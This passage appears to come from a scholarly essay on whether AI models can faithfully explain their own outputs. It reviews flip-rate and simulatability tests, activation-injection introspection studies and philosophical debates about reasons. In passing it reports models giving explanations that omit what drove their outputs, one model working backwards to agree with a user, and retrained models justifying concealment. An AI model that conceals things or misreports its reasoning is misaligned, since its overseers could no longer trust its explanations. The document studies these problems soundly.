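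Anyone can check this explanation by giving the edited review back to the model. If the model still calls it negative, the explanation is wrong about the model's behaviour. Randl and colleagues found that such edits could be highly faithful and close to the original, but people have to check each one. When the researchers asked models for the most important phrases in a text, the phrases often agreed with human judgement but didn't fully match the models' decision process.

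Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran the edit test on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, edited it to get a different classification, and then classified the edited text. One task was to judge film reviews, and the other was to judge how one sentence bears logically on another. They measured faithfulness as

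flip rate = edits that changed the classification ÷ all edits

Larger models had much higher flip rates. The correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87, and the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made more of their changes in passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, with a correlation of 0.78.

Lanham and colleagues had found that larger models were less faithful, but the two tests measure different things. A large model may not need its chain of thought to reach an answer, but it may be better at writing a text that will produce a different answer.

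A model could achieve a high flip rate without knowing anything about itself. Most people could turn a negative review into a positive one, and any competent model would probably classify the edited text differently. Larger models may just be better at writing clearly positive or negative reviews. To show self-knowledge, a model's edits would have to change its own classifications more often than edits by an equally skilled writer who knew nothing about that model.

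Kalyvas and colleagues also found that an explanation can become more plausible and less faithful at the same time. In one version of the test, models first identified the key evidence for their classification and then edited that evidence. These edits were smaller and overlapped more with the evidence people had marked, but they changed the classification less often.

Like any counterfactual, an edit that changes the model's output shows only one change that would have been enough, not everything in the original text that the model relied on.

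Another approach is to ask a model to rate the importance of each word and then test the ratings by deleting words. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, did this with ChatGPT on film reviews. ChatGPT's ratings scored about as well as LIME on faithfulness measures such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but often disagreed with LIME about which words mattered.

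This isn't strong evidence that the ratings were faithful, because the deletion scores depend on small changes in confidence and ChatGPT gave its confidence in rough figures such as 0.8 or 1. Huang and colleagues concluded that these figures were too coarse for the scores to be very meaningful.

### Predicting the model's other answers

The edit test examines one change, generated by the model itself. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used a broader test based on simulatability, which is how well a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model's explanation for answering that eagles can fly is that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that penguins can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model's other answers.

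GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. Given that explanation, readers would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly isn't hard to find there. The explanation was reasonable as a statement about Morocco, but it would lead readers to predict GPT-4's second answer incorrectly.

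The full test works like this:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write related questions that the explanation might help to answer.
3. Readers work out what answer to each question follows from the explanation, or say that none does.
4. The original model answers the questions, and researchers compare its answers with the readers' expectations.

Precision is the share of expectations that turn out to be right:

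precision = correct expectations ÷ questions for which the explanation implies an answer

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the explanations implied an answer to 58.7% of the related questions. In the other task, models chose the better of two replies to a post, and GPT-4 replaced the human readers.

| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, explanation after answer | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, explanation after answer |
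|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing a reply | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues measured the precision of an explanation by how often readers could use it to correctly predict the model's answers to related questions. Random guessing would give 50%. They expected chains of thought to be more precise than explanations written after the answer, because the model writes them before it answers, but they found no clear difference. When they made a model explain the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the content of the explanations strongly affected readers' predictions.

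Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012). People's plausibility ratings agreed with one another much more (0.388), so careless rating can't explain the result. Developers who train models on people's approval may therefore make explanations more convincing without making them better guides to the models' behaviour.

A reader's wrong expectation doesn't prove that the explanation was unfaithful. GPT-4 may really have relied on the rarity of pork in its first answer and on something else in its second. The reader and the model may also disagree about a fact. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that says in an explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks, then denies that pigs can. If it treats pigs as herbivores, its answers are consistent.

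Precision also counts predictions that readers would have got right without the explanation, so it can overstate how much the explanation helps. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) instead measures the gain in simulatability, by having a predictor guess the model's answer to a new question before and after seeing the explanation.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores a model's explanations of its own answers by how much they improve a second model's predictions of the first model's behaviour, using a normalised measure. In one example, which uses data on heart disease, a model gives an answer about a patient and explains it. The second model then uses the explanation to predict what the first would answer about a related case. The explanations helped to predict behaviour for every model tested.

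Because the predictor is a model, this result shows that the information is in the text, but not that a patient or a loan applicant could use it. A gain is also an average over many explanations. A lender could know that its model's explanations usually help people predict the model's decisions and still not know whether a particular applicant had received a good one.

### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the explanations models give of their own outputs aren't really explanations. When someone asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts a suitable text. A true explanation of the mechanism would draw on the parameters, activations or training data that produced the output. The model's explanation can't reflect that information if the model can't use it when writing. Asking for the answer and the explanation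 in a single prompt doesn't remove the problem.

Sarkar calls language models' explanations of their own outputs "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain. He cites New York lawyers who gave a court a brief containing nonexistent cases that ChatGPT had generated. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. This shows the danger of relying on a model to verify its own output. The lawyers needed to look up the cases. Even a perfect account of ChatGPT's internal mechanism would have been a roundabout way to check them.

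Sarkar's argument is weakest in its claim about what information the model can use. Most current language models are transformers, which use attention to draw on the activations they computed while processing earlier words, as well as on the words themselves. Some information about how the model produced an answer can therefore be available when it generates the explanation, but experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses it.

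An explanation can also be informative without this kind of inspection. The same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so a tendency to penalize applicants for short credit histories could show up in both. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports evidence that models' explanations of themselves reveal information that an outside observer lacks. This evidence counts against the view that such explanations have no special connection to the model they describe.

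Sarkar also accepts LIME and SHAP as real explanations, and both can work purely by running a model on altered inputs. If that connects them closely enough to the model, self-explanations deserve similar credit, but only if they have passed the same kind of behavioural test.

His practical advice doesn't depend on the claim that self-explanation is impossible. He thinks users of a spreadsheet formula need to know what it does, not how the model came to write it. He suggests that a model asked to explain itself first state that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. Arguments on both sides also looked like the most promising format in the study by Palod and colleagues.

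### Whether models can detect their own internal states

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report on their activations. He sets four conditions for introspection:

- The model's report is accurate.
- It depends on the internal state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- It doesn't come from reading the model's own earlier output.
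- The model registers the state internally before putting it into words.

A model that calls itself a transformer meets the first condition but not the second, because it may just be repeating something from its training.

Lindsey's main method is to place a known pattern in a model's activations and ask the model about it. To find a pattern for capital letters, he recorded the model's activations for text in capitals and subtracted those for a comparison text. He then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything from which it could have inferred the pattern.

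Asking whether a model notices an injected thought matters because a strong pattern for "love" could push the model to write "love" without recognizing its own state. Answering that question requires a further step. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which uses a similar prompt, counts a report as identifying the pattern only if the model reports an injected thought about the right word or a closely related one. Lindsey concedes that he has only indirect evidence for his fourth condition.

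Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models tested, detecting and identifying patterns about 20% of the time with the best choice of layer and strength. Even in successful trials, the model may have invented other details, such as that the pattern felt "overly intense".

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on Sarkar's argument. He forced a model to give the unsuitable reply "bread" and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally called the reply an accident. But when he added the pattern for bread to its activations before the reply, the model said it had intended the reply. The conversation contained the same words both times, so the difference must have come from the activations.

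Some reports about an earlier output therefore depend on the internal states that came before it. The experiment also shows that such a report can be wrong, since the model accepted a reply as its own even though the researcher had chosen it.

A model may also fail to report a state it can detect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected patterns into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the earlier part of a conversation. The model reported an injection in only 0.3% of cases, although its activations contained clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, the reporting rate rose to 39.9%, while false reports rose by 0.6 percentage points.

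Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts into the model, and its reports carried up to 1.05 bits of information about which one. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would take about 3.17 bits, so the reports were better than guesses but far from reliable. The model's denials were also weak evidence, since adding one document could change them.

These experiments test whether a model notices an artificial disturbance. Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how far the results apply under normal conditions. A model could be good at detecting injected thoughts and still be unable to tell our applicant why it counted her credit history against her.

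### Training models to describe their own computations

Li and colleagues trained models to answer questions much closer to hers. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint at the end, then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed, and to what. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on these results to predict the effect of removing the hint. For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to make the same predictions about Qwen.

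| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Predictions entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The hint changed the answer in about half the cases, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Training therefore corrected much of the failure shown by the cue test, at least when the model was asked directly about a known hint. The trained model may still not mention a hint unprompted or recognise an influence nobody asked about.

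The gap between Qwen and Llama suggests that a model has an advantage in explaining itself, which Li and colleagues call privileged access. But Qwen may have this advantage without inspecting itself. It could predict what it would say without the hint by answering the question as it normally would, since a copy of Qwen will tend to give the same answers as Qwen.

Results from a task about internal activations make that explanation less likely. The researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations with those from a different sentence, and trained Qwen and Llama to predict the effect on Qwen's output. The trained Qwen was entirely correct in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for the trained Llama and 5.0% for Qwen without this training.

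In another task, models learned to describe what activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B, and researchers scored the descriptions out of 100 on how well they matched reference labels. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first aligned its activations with those of the smaller model. The advantage seems to come from having activations similar to those being explained, which closely related models also have, so it isn't unique to the model itself.

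The reference labels came from automated methods and contained errors. A model trained on them can learn to repeat those errors, so agreement with the labels doesn't prove that a description is right. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases people must always check such descriptions against more rigorous methods.

They also trained a separate copy of the model to explain the original, which they left unchanged. A lender could likewise use one model for decisions and a trained copy for explanations. If it also used the copy for decisions, it would have to check the explanations again, because training may have changed how the copy decides.

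## Whether a model's output can be explained by reasons

Suppose the lender's trained copy passes every check and correctly indicates that a long credit history would have got the applicant her loan. She then knows what difference her short history made. If a loan officer had refused her, she could also ask why he thought a short history was a good reason to refuse, and argue with his answer. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can explain a model's output by reasons of this kind.

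### Three kinds of reason

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe a man named John who suspects that he has a contagious blood disease. He knows that the blood donation service tests all donated blood and tells donors if they have the disease. He can't be bothered to see his doctor, so he gives blood when the donation van visits his university. "Reason" can mean three different things in this case:

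- An explanatory reason is any fact that helps to explain the act. John's laziness is one, even if he would never cite it as a point in favour of giving blood.
- A motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which he acted, here that the service would test his blood and tell him the result.
- A normative reason counts for or against the act, whether or not it moved him. Patients need blood, which counts in favour, but John wasn't thinking of them. The risk of infecting someone counts against, and Babic and colleagues conclude that he should have gone to his doctor.

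Babic and colleagues treat explanatory and motivating reasons as the same. Separating them helps when discussing models, because a model's output always has causes, whether or not the model has motives.

The applicant's low income, her short history and the past loans in the training data are all explanatory reasons for the estimate of 40%. If 40 in 100 applicants like her default, the lender has a normative reason to refuse her. The lender's staff had a motivating reason for setting the limit at 30%, perhaps that riskier loans lose money. The dispute is over whether the model had a motivating reason for its estimate. To have one, it would have to take a short history to count in favour of a high estimate, and not merely return a higher number when the history is short.

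A good reason for an output may have played no part in producing it. Suppose the lender switches to a model that uses only postcodes. The new model also returns 40% for this applicant, and the refusal letter cites her short credit history. People with short histories default more often, so the letter contains a normative reason for refusing her. But the model didn't use her history, so a longer one would not have changed the output.

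### Explaining a model by its beliefs and goals

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations that treat a model as having beliefs and goals. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a machine takes over a decision from people, we should ask for the same kind of explanation as we asked of them, unless something about the machine calls for more.
2. To judge a person's decision, we seldom need to know what happened in her brain. We need to know what she believed and what she wanted.
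3. Such an explanation is enough because it is short, and because it lets us predict her other decisions much better than chance.
4. We can explain many models' outputs in a way that is also short and predictive.
5. So an explanation that cites a model's beliefs and goals is often enough for judging whether its decision was justified.

Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that we can talk about a model's beliefs. Predicting a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program would take enormous effort. It is far easier to treat the computer as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. One can then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves and expect the computer to choose one of the best few. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Zerilli claims only that attributing beliefs to machines can serve the same purpose as attributing them to people,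 not that machines literally have beliefs.

A model that advises a parole board would have two kinds of beliefs, the facts that someone enters about the prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training. In Zerilli's simplified example, one such generalisation is that prisoners over 21 whose offence scores above 8 out of 10 are high-risk. Someone who knew this and a few similar rules could predict that the model will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence scored 7 as low-risk. The model's goal is just to assign risk scores, and Zerilli concedes that such goals are rather trivial.

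He interprets the wolf and husky case in the same way. On his account, the classifier believed that snow indicates a wolf, found snow in the picture and concluded that the animal was a wolf. This explanation doesn't justify the output, but it lets anyone who knows what a wolf is see that the output was unjustified.

Knowing what a model "believes" is sometimes not enough to judge its output. One medical model associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A reviewer who learned only that the model "believes" asthma improves a patient's chances couldn't tell whether to follow its advice. Zerilli accepts that people need deeper explanations in some such cases, and when they have to repair a faulty system.

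Zerilli's argument is weakest where he says that predictions verify an explanation by showing that the factors it cites were at work. Predictions can't show this when two factors nearly always occur together. If a model relies on postcode, and almost everyone with a short credit history lives in the same few postcodes, the explanation "the model believes short histories are risky" will predict its outputs very well. An applicant who trusted that explanation could still spend three years building up her credit history without improving her chances.

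Zerilli discusses a similar case, in which an explanation cites race although the model uses only age and criminal history. He calls the explanation misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. Such an explanation could alert an auditor to unequal treatment. Our applicant needs an explanation that also predicts what happens when someone changes her history but not her postcode, which is Woodward's test for a causal explanation. An explanation that passes this test is useful whether or not we call the cause a belief. Zerilli allows for this, saying that other explanations may serve just as well if they are short and predictive.

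### Settling a disagreement with a model

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from the people who work with a model's recommendations:

1. When an important decision wrongs someone, there should be a person she can properly blame.
2. Developers often can't foresee a particular bad output, so a person should make the final decision after seeing the model's recommendation.
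3. People are responsible for an act only if they were in a position to know what they were doing.
4. When the model disagrees with someone whose own reasons aren't conclusive, he can't tell which of them is right unless he knows the model's reasons.
5. So he needs the model's reasons in order to decide responsibly.

In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert considers April one of the three best candidates for a job, but the hiring system leaves her out of its top three. The system may be biased against Black women, or it may have found that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert's choice to keep or drop her would be arbitrary. He could follow the system only when it matches his own judgment, but then it would be of little use.

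Herbert may disagree with the facts the system relies on, or with how those facts affect its recommendation. Baum and colleagues imagine that April studied at Yale, but that her mother had bribed the university to admit her. Herbert would learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April without the bribe. He still couldn't tell whether the bribe only cancelled the credit she would have got for Yale or also counted against her, perhaps as a sign of poor character. He might agree with one and not the other. Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations to show what each consideration counted for or against, how strongly, and whether it cancelled or strengthened another.

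They use "motivating reason" loosely, to mean information that plays a certain role in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of it. Where a system contains no recognisable reasoning, they suggest building a simpler system that behaves similarly on nearby inputs, as LIME does, and taking the reasons from that.

A model's behaviour doesn't always show whether a consideration was a reason for the output or strengthened another reason. In the loan table, low income adds 10 points to the estimate when the history is long and 15 when it is short, so one could call low income a reason for a higher estimate and say that a short history strengthens it. But a short history adds 15 points at a good income and 20 at a low one, so one could also call the short history the reason and say that low income strengthens it. Both descriptions fit every row, so whoever wrote the explanation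 would have to choose between them.

The people in these examples don't need that choice. A loan officer may think the applicant's low income shouldn't count against her because she has large savings. He can see from the table that the estimate would be 25% with a good income, which is under the limit. Herbert can learn more about the bribe by comparing April with an otherwise identical candidate without Yale or the bribe. If the system ranks April lower, the bribe did more than cancel the credit for Yale. Baum and colleagues make a strong case that people need to know what difference each consideration made, but this doesn't show that the considerations were the model's own reasons.

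### Graff's reply

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues. He considers two families of theories about what it takes to explain a decision by someone's reasons, and holds that neither fits these explanation methods.

According to causal and dispositional theories, a person's motivating reasons depend on states that cause or dispose her to act in certain ways. A black-box model also has such states, but Graff objects that it is unclear how they could ground the normative attitudes that belong to motivating reasons, such as taking something to count in favour of an act. Flour on a kitchen scale plays a role in determining the scale's output, but nobody thinks the scale regards the flour as a reason. Baum and colleagues' loose definition therefore needs some further condition to exclude the scale.

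Interpretative theories hold that a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Graff infers from this that anyone giving such an explanation must be able to accurately answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker, and that the decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs we can recognise.

A loan officer meets both requirements. If an applicant asks why he counted her short credit history against her, he can say that people with short histories haven't yet shown that they repay, and that he doesn't want the bank to lose money. She can keep asking, and his answers will make sense to her because she understands wanting to avoid a loss. If a model refuses her instead, she can use LIME to find how much weight her history had, and a developer can add that the weight came from past loans. Neither answer describes anything the model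 saw as a reason to refuse her, because the wish to avoid losses was the lender's.

Graff concludes that people should understand the results of these methods as causal explanations or something similar. He warns that talk of a model's reasons may give users false expectations and lead them to rely too much on the model.

In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend the opposite view, that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by its practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the observation that people rely on these systems because they perform well. A possible next step, found in the earlier paper by Baum and colleagues, is that a system that works well reliably gives recommendations that the facts favour, across many situations. If a lender's model reliably estimates a high risk of default where there is good reason to expect default, it seems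 natural to explain its estimates by those reasons.

A system can work well in the situations people have tried and still respond to the wrong facts, as the wolf classifier did. Success is evidence that the system's outputs match normative reasons, but Graff asks what would make any of those reasons the system's own. Working well is not enough, because kitchen scales also work well and have no reasons of their own.

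One could look inside the network to see whether reasons explain its output. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) takes what it calls a first step by using a formal theory of reasons to interpret networks. It cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued in 2025 that researchers should explain AI systems by their goals and models of the world, but that there are no "broad and reliable techniques" for finding these yet.

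Another option is to build a system that works from explicit reasons. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes a design that selects the reasons that apply to the current situation from a general stock and weighs them by a logic in which stronger reasons can override weaker ones. Its inferences serve as its justifications, so the two can't differ. This match is guaranteed only for the step from observations to guidance. If another part of the system wrongly recorded an applicant's income as low, the system would correctly report that it relied on low income, but the applicant's income would not actually be low.

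Some philosophers also connect acting for reasons with having a choice. *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025) contrasts people, who can use a power or refrain from using it, with a fragile glass, which breaks whenever something strikes it, and suggests that current AI systems plausibly lack the human kind of power. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) replies in effect that explaining a system by its beliefs and goals already involves treating it as choosing among options, and that the usefulness of such explanations supports that view. This reply is less convincing for simple models. We can cite the short history to explain why the loan model returned 40% rather than 20%, without supposing that it could have returned 20% for the same applicant.

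### Normative reasons without motives

Babic and colleagues agree with Graff that the usual explanation methods don't provide motivating reasons, but they think people can do without such reasons. In their view, someone affected by an automated decision is owed a justification, which consists of normative reasons. They also think a model that is reliable and justifiable deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

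They offer two comparisons. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol because of the trials and institutions behind it, although nobody fully understands how it works. An appeal judge reviews the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion and doesn't try to discover what actually led the trial judge to the decision.

In Babic and colleagues' main example, a patient called Tom asks why he is so far down the queue for a kidney transplant. LIME would give him the weights of a substitute model, which need not correspond to anything morally relevant. A justification would cite how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how long he would live with it compared with other patients. It might also have to show that his race played no part. Suppose the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the next 50 to Black patients in their twenties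 in good health. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place in that queue, however well someone explained the algorithm.

This fits much of what the loan applicant might ask. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) note that people subject to an AI system's decision want to know why the outcome is right as well as how the system produced it. To defend its 30% limit, a lender has to discuss default rates and fairness. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that explanation methods can supply reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs to the public. These methods can contribute to a justification, for instance by showing that a model relied on income, but someone still has to argue that income is a proper basis for the decision.

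A model that gives the correct output because of an irrelevant feature of the input is a harder test for justifiability. *Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration* mentions a classifier that identifies the correct type of tumour because of a text mark at the edge of the image. A pathologist could justify the diagnosis by pointing to the cells, and her normative reasons would all be sound. But the model may fail at a hospital whose scanner prints a different mark.

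Such a model isn't reliable, as Babic and colleagues could answer, but it would look reliable in tests on images from the first hospital, and nobody would think to remove the marks unless they suspected that the model used them. We can generalize from paracetamol trials to future patients because the drug acts on similar bodies. We can infer much less from a model's success in one hospital about how it will do in the next if it depends on something printed on the scan. Knowing what caused an output helps to establish where the model is reliable.

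Their own examples support the same conclusion. They describe a transplant algorithm that is fair except that it reduces the chances of patients who drive red sports cars, and say people would rightly lose trust in it if they learned this. Yet each patient's place in the queue might be defensible on medical grounds, especially if several orders were acceptable, so the objection is to what produced the order. They also admit in a footnote that an appeal judge would take notice of evidence that the trial judge took a bribe, even though the bribe changes nothing in the written opinion.

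In another example, a parent asks a child why he threw a rock at a window. Babic and colleagues say the parent wants normative reasons, and would be impatient with an account of how the child bent down and moved his arm. But they have the parent ask why the child thought it was acceptable, which is a question about his motivating reasons, the considerations he acted on. The example shows that people don't want a record of movements, which doesn't rule out motivating reasons.

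So normative reasons can be enough to defend a decision, as long as people have other evidence that nothing improper produced it. Babic and colleagues allow for part of this when they say a justification can rest on outcomes, process or both. They also think people should generally write the justifications, because facts alone can't determine which ethical principle to apply. A language model could draft Tom's letter, but someone at the hospital would have to judge whether its reasons were good and take responsibility for them.

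### Language models and follow-up questions

Graff's argument concerns methods such as LIME, which explain a classifier's outputs but can't respond to follow-up questions. A language model can respond, so each of his requirements has to be reconsidered. His doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, addresses whether AI systems in general can respond properly to moral and practical reasons.

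A language model can easily produce answers to normative why-questions. It can tell our applicant why a short history matters, why the lender should avoid losses, and why the limit isn't 45%. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate about the decision-maker, and the tests described earlier show that models' explanations often leave out factors that influenced their outputs. If the lender's language model is explaining an estimate from a separate credit model, its answers may only be informed guesses about what credit models usually do.

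It is also less clear that a language model has no recognisable concerns than that a classifier has none. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that leading models already have considerable normative competence, and that they can pick out the morally relevant features of new cases and govern their behaviour by long documents of principles. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that current language models arguably respond to reasons to some extent, because they have to track what their users want. It asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own.

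One reply is that tracking what a user wants can lead a model away from the reasons that bear on its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku was responding to the user when it worked backwards from his answer to the cosine problem, but the fact that he had reached that answer was only weak evidence that it was correct.

*Follow the Norm* (2026) shows that further training can change a model's apparent concerns. Researchers trained models on examples of people breaking social norms, then examined how the models justified harmful actions. The original models defaulted to safety and transparency, while the retrained ones justified concealing things to protect the user or avoid bad consequences. Anyone can recognise these concerns, but a model's text can express a concern that had no influence on its action.

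The experiment also bears on Zerilli's argument, which assumes a model's good faith. He thought this was safe because the supervised systems he discussed aren't sophisticated enough to have deceptive or ulterior motives. That may be true of a network that scores prisoners, but it is a poor assumption about a language model that can write a justification for concealing something.

The hardest requirement to settle is that something in the model ground a normative attitude. A language model can write in its chain of thought that a short history counts against the applicant. If changing that sentence changes the model's recommendation, then a statement about what counts against her helped to produce the output. No such statement helps to produce a kitchen scale's reading. Lanham and colleagues found that how much a model's output depends on its chain of thought varies greatly from task to task,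 so one would have to establish this dependence for each kind of decision. Graff could also reply that the statement affected the output without the model taking a short history to count against anyone.

*Artificial Persons* suggests that if we can determine when a system isn't acting from a given reason, we can probably determine when it is. The same experiments bear on both questions, but they are better at ruling reasons out. If removing a consideration never changes the output, that is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on it. If removing it does change the output, the consideration was a cause, but not necessarily a motivating reason.

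The philosopher Robert Brandom's account of reason-giving offers a further test, which Muhammad applies to a short answer from Claude in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. On this account, people who give a reason commit themselves to accepting what follows from it, and to repairing or withdrawing it when someone shows that it conflicts with something else they have said. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* makes the related point that people adjust their later conduct to fit the reasons they have given.

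The lender could try this on its own language model. Suppose the model cites the applicant's short credit history, and she produces records of ten years of loan repayments abroad. If the short history was its reason, the model should change its recommendation, or explain why foreign records don't count and then disregard them for other applicants too. If it accepts the records and still recommends refusal without giving another reason, something else probably drove the recommendation. The lender should also try a bad objection, such as that she has always paid for her groceries on time, because a model that changes its recommendation for that as well is yielding to pressure.

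## Human reason-giving as the standard of comparison

A loan officer might do no better with the applicant's foreign records. Suppose he refused her because he disliked her manner, but sincerely believes the reason was her short credit history. When she shows him records of ten years of repayments abroad, he accepts them, but still feels she is a bad risk and finds another reason to refuse her. People often accept explanations from officials like him, and some philosophers argue it is unfair to ask more of a machine.

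### The equal opacity argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue in this way, and Buckner (2021), in *Comparative Bias in the Science of Machine Behaviour*, makes a similar comparison. The philosopher Uwe Peters, who rejects the argument, calls it the equal opacity argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People often don't know what caused their decisions, and they often invent their reasons afterwards.
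2. Other people accept these reasons as good enough, even for important decisions.
3. The workings of a neural network are no more hidden than those of a brain, and explanation methods can supply similar reasons for its outputs.
4. The standard should depend on how much is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.
5. So reasons of this kind should be good enough for a machine's decisions too.

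Zerilli and colleagues take many of their examples from courts. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents for something to justify it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, although that view may rest on little more than the witness's manner. In lending, they cite a researcher's remark that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one, though the checker would probably not record appearance as a reason.

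They think people should have a right to an explanation, and disagree only about what it should contain. They want it to cover what a person's reasons usually cover, such as which factors counted and how much. In one of their examples, an insurer tells a driver that she would have got the cheapest price if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They consider an account of the network's inner workings too long and technical for most purposes. They also worry that demanding one would keep the best models out of medicine, law and finance, where those models could do the most good.

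Buckner thinks critics often judge machines against an exaggerated picture of human thought, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". But his conclusion is weaker than the fifth step. He says only that neural networks have no fundamental interpretability problem that human minds don't share, and he allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines.

Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque judges and doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. Young (2022) reports on their work for the British Psychological Society.

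### Evidence that people misreport their reasons

The first premise draws heavily on Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. People were sometimes unaware of something that had strongly influenced them, sometimes aware of it but not of its influence, and sometimes unaware even of their own response.

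Part of the case was that observers and the people they observed gave similar explanations. If an observer can guess an explanation, the person who made the decision may be guessing too. This is weak evidence of error, because both may guess correctly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called the review selective and argued that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain the data. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) re-examines their best-known study, in which people explained their choice of stockings, and argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to detect.

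Buckner describes more striking cases, in patients whose surgeons cut the connections between the two halves of the brain to reduce seizures. Researchers can show an instruction such as "get up and walk" to the right half alone, and the patient gets up. The left half, which produces most speech, hasn't received the instruction. When the researchers ask the patient why he got up, he may say he wanted a Coke from the kitchen.

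People with undamaged brains do something similar in experiments on "choice blindness". Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had not made.

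The participants couldn't have given a true explanation, because they hadn't made the choice they were asked to explain. The experiment shows that people can give a convincing reason without knowing the cause, but not how often they do so when they did make the choice. A preference between two faces is also a poor model for a loan decision. A loan officer who works through a written policy with the form in front of him has much better evidence of what he relied on, although he may still overlook the effect of the applicant's clothes.

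Buckner compares human rationalising with a program that Ehsan and colleagues built to explain a network's moves in the video game *Frogger*. They collected explanations from people playing the game, and the program learned to attach similar explanations to the network's moves in similar situations. People preferred these explanations to a display of the network's confidence in each move, though the display was probably closer to the actual cause. The developers conceded that the features named in an explanation had no direct causal link to the move.

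The comparison is fair for past moves. But a person who explains a move also makes the next one, and the explanation might influence it, whereas the *Frogger* program has no influence on the network's next move.

### Peters on stating a reason and keeping to it

Peters develops this difference in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. He accepts that people sometimes invent reasons, but he argues that someone who states a reason is often both describing her mind and committing herself to thinking and acting as a person with that reason would. Philosophers call this "mindshaping".

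Suppose a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of work experience, then hires someone with just as little. Her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent, rather than calmly conclude that experience matters to her only on some days. Peters thinks such criticism would be hard to explain if stating a reason involved no commitment. People learn as they grow up to match their actions to their words, because this makes it easier for others to cooperate with them. As a result, a stated reason can become true of later decisions even if it was false of the first.

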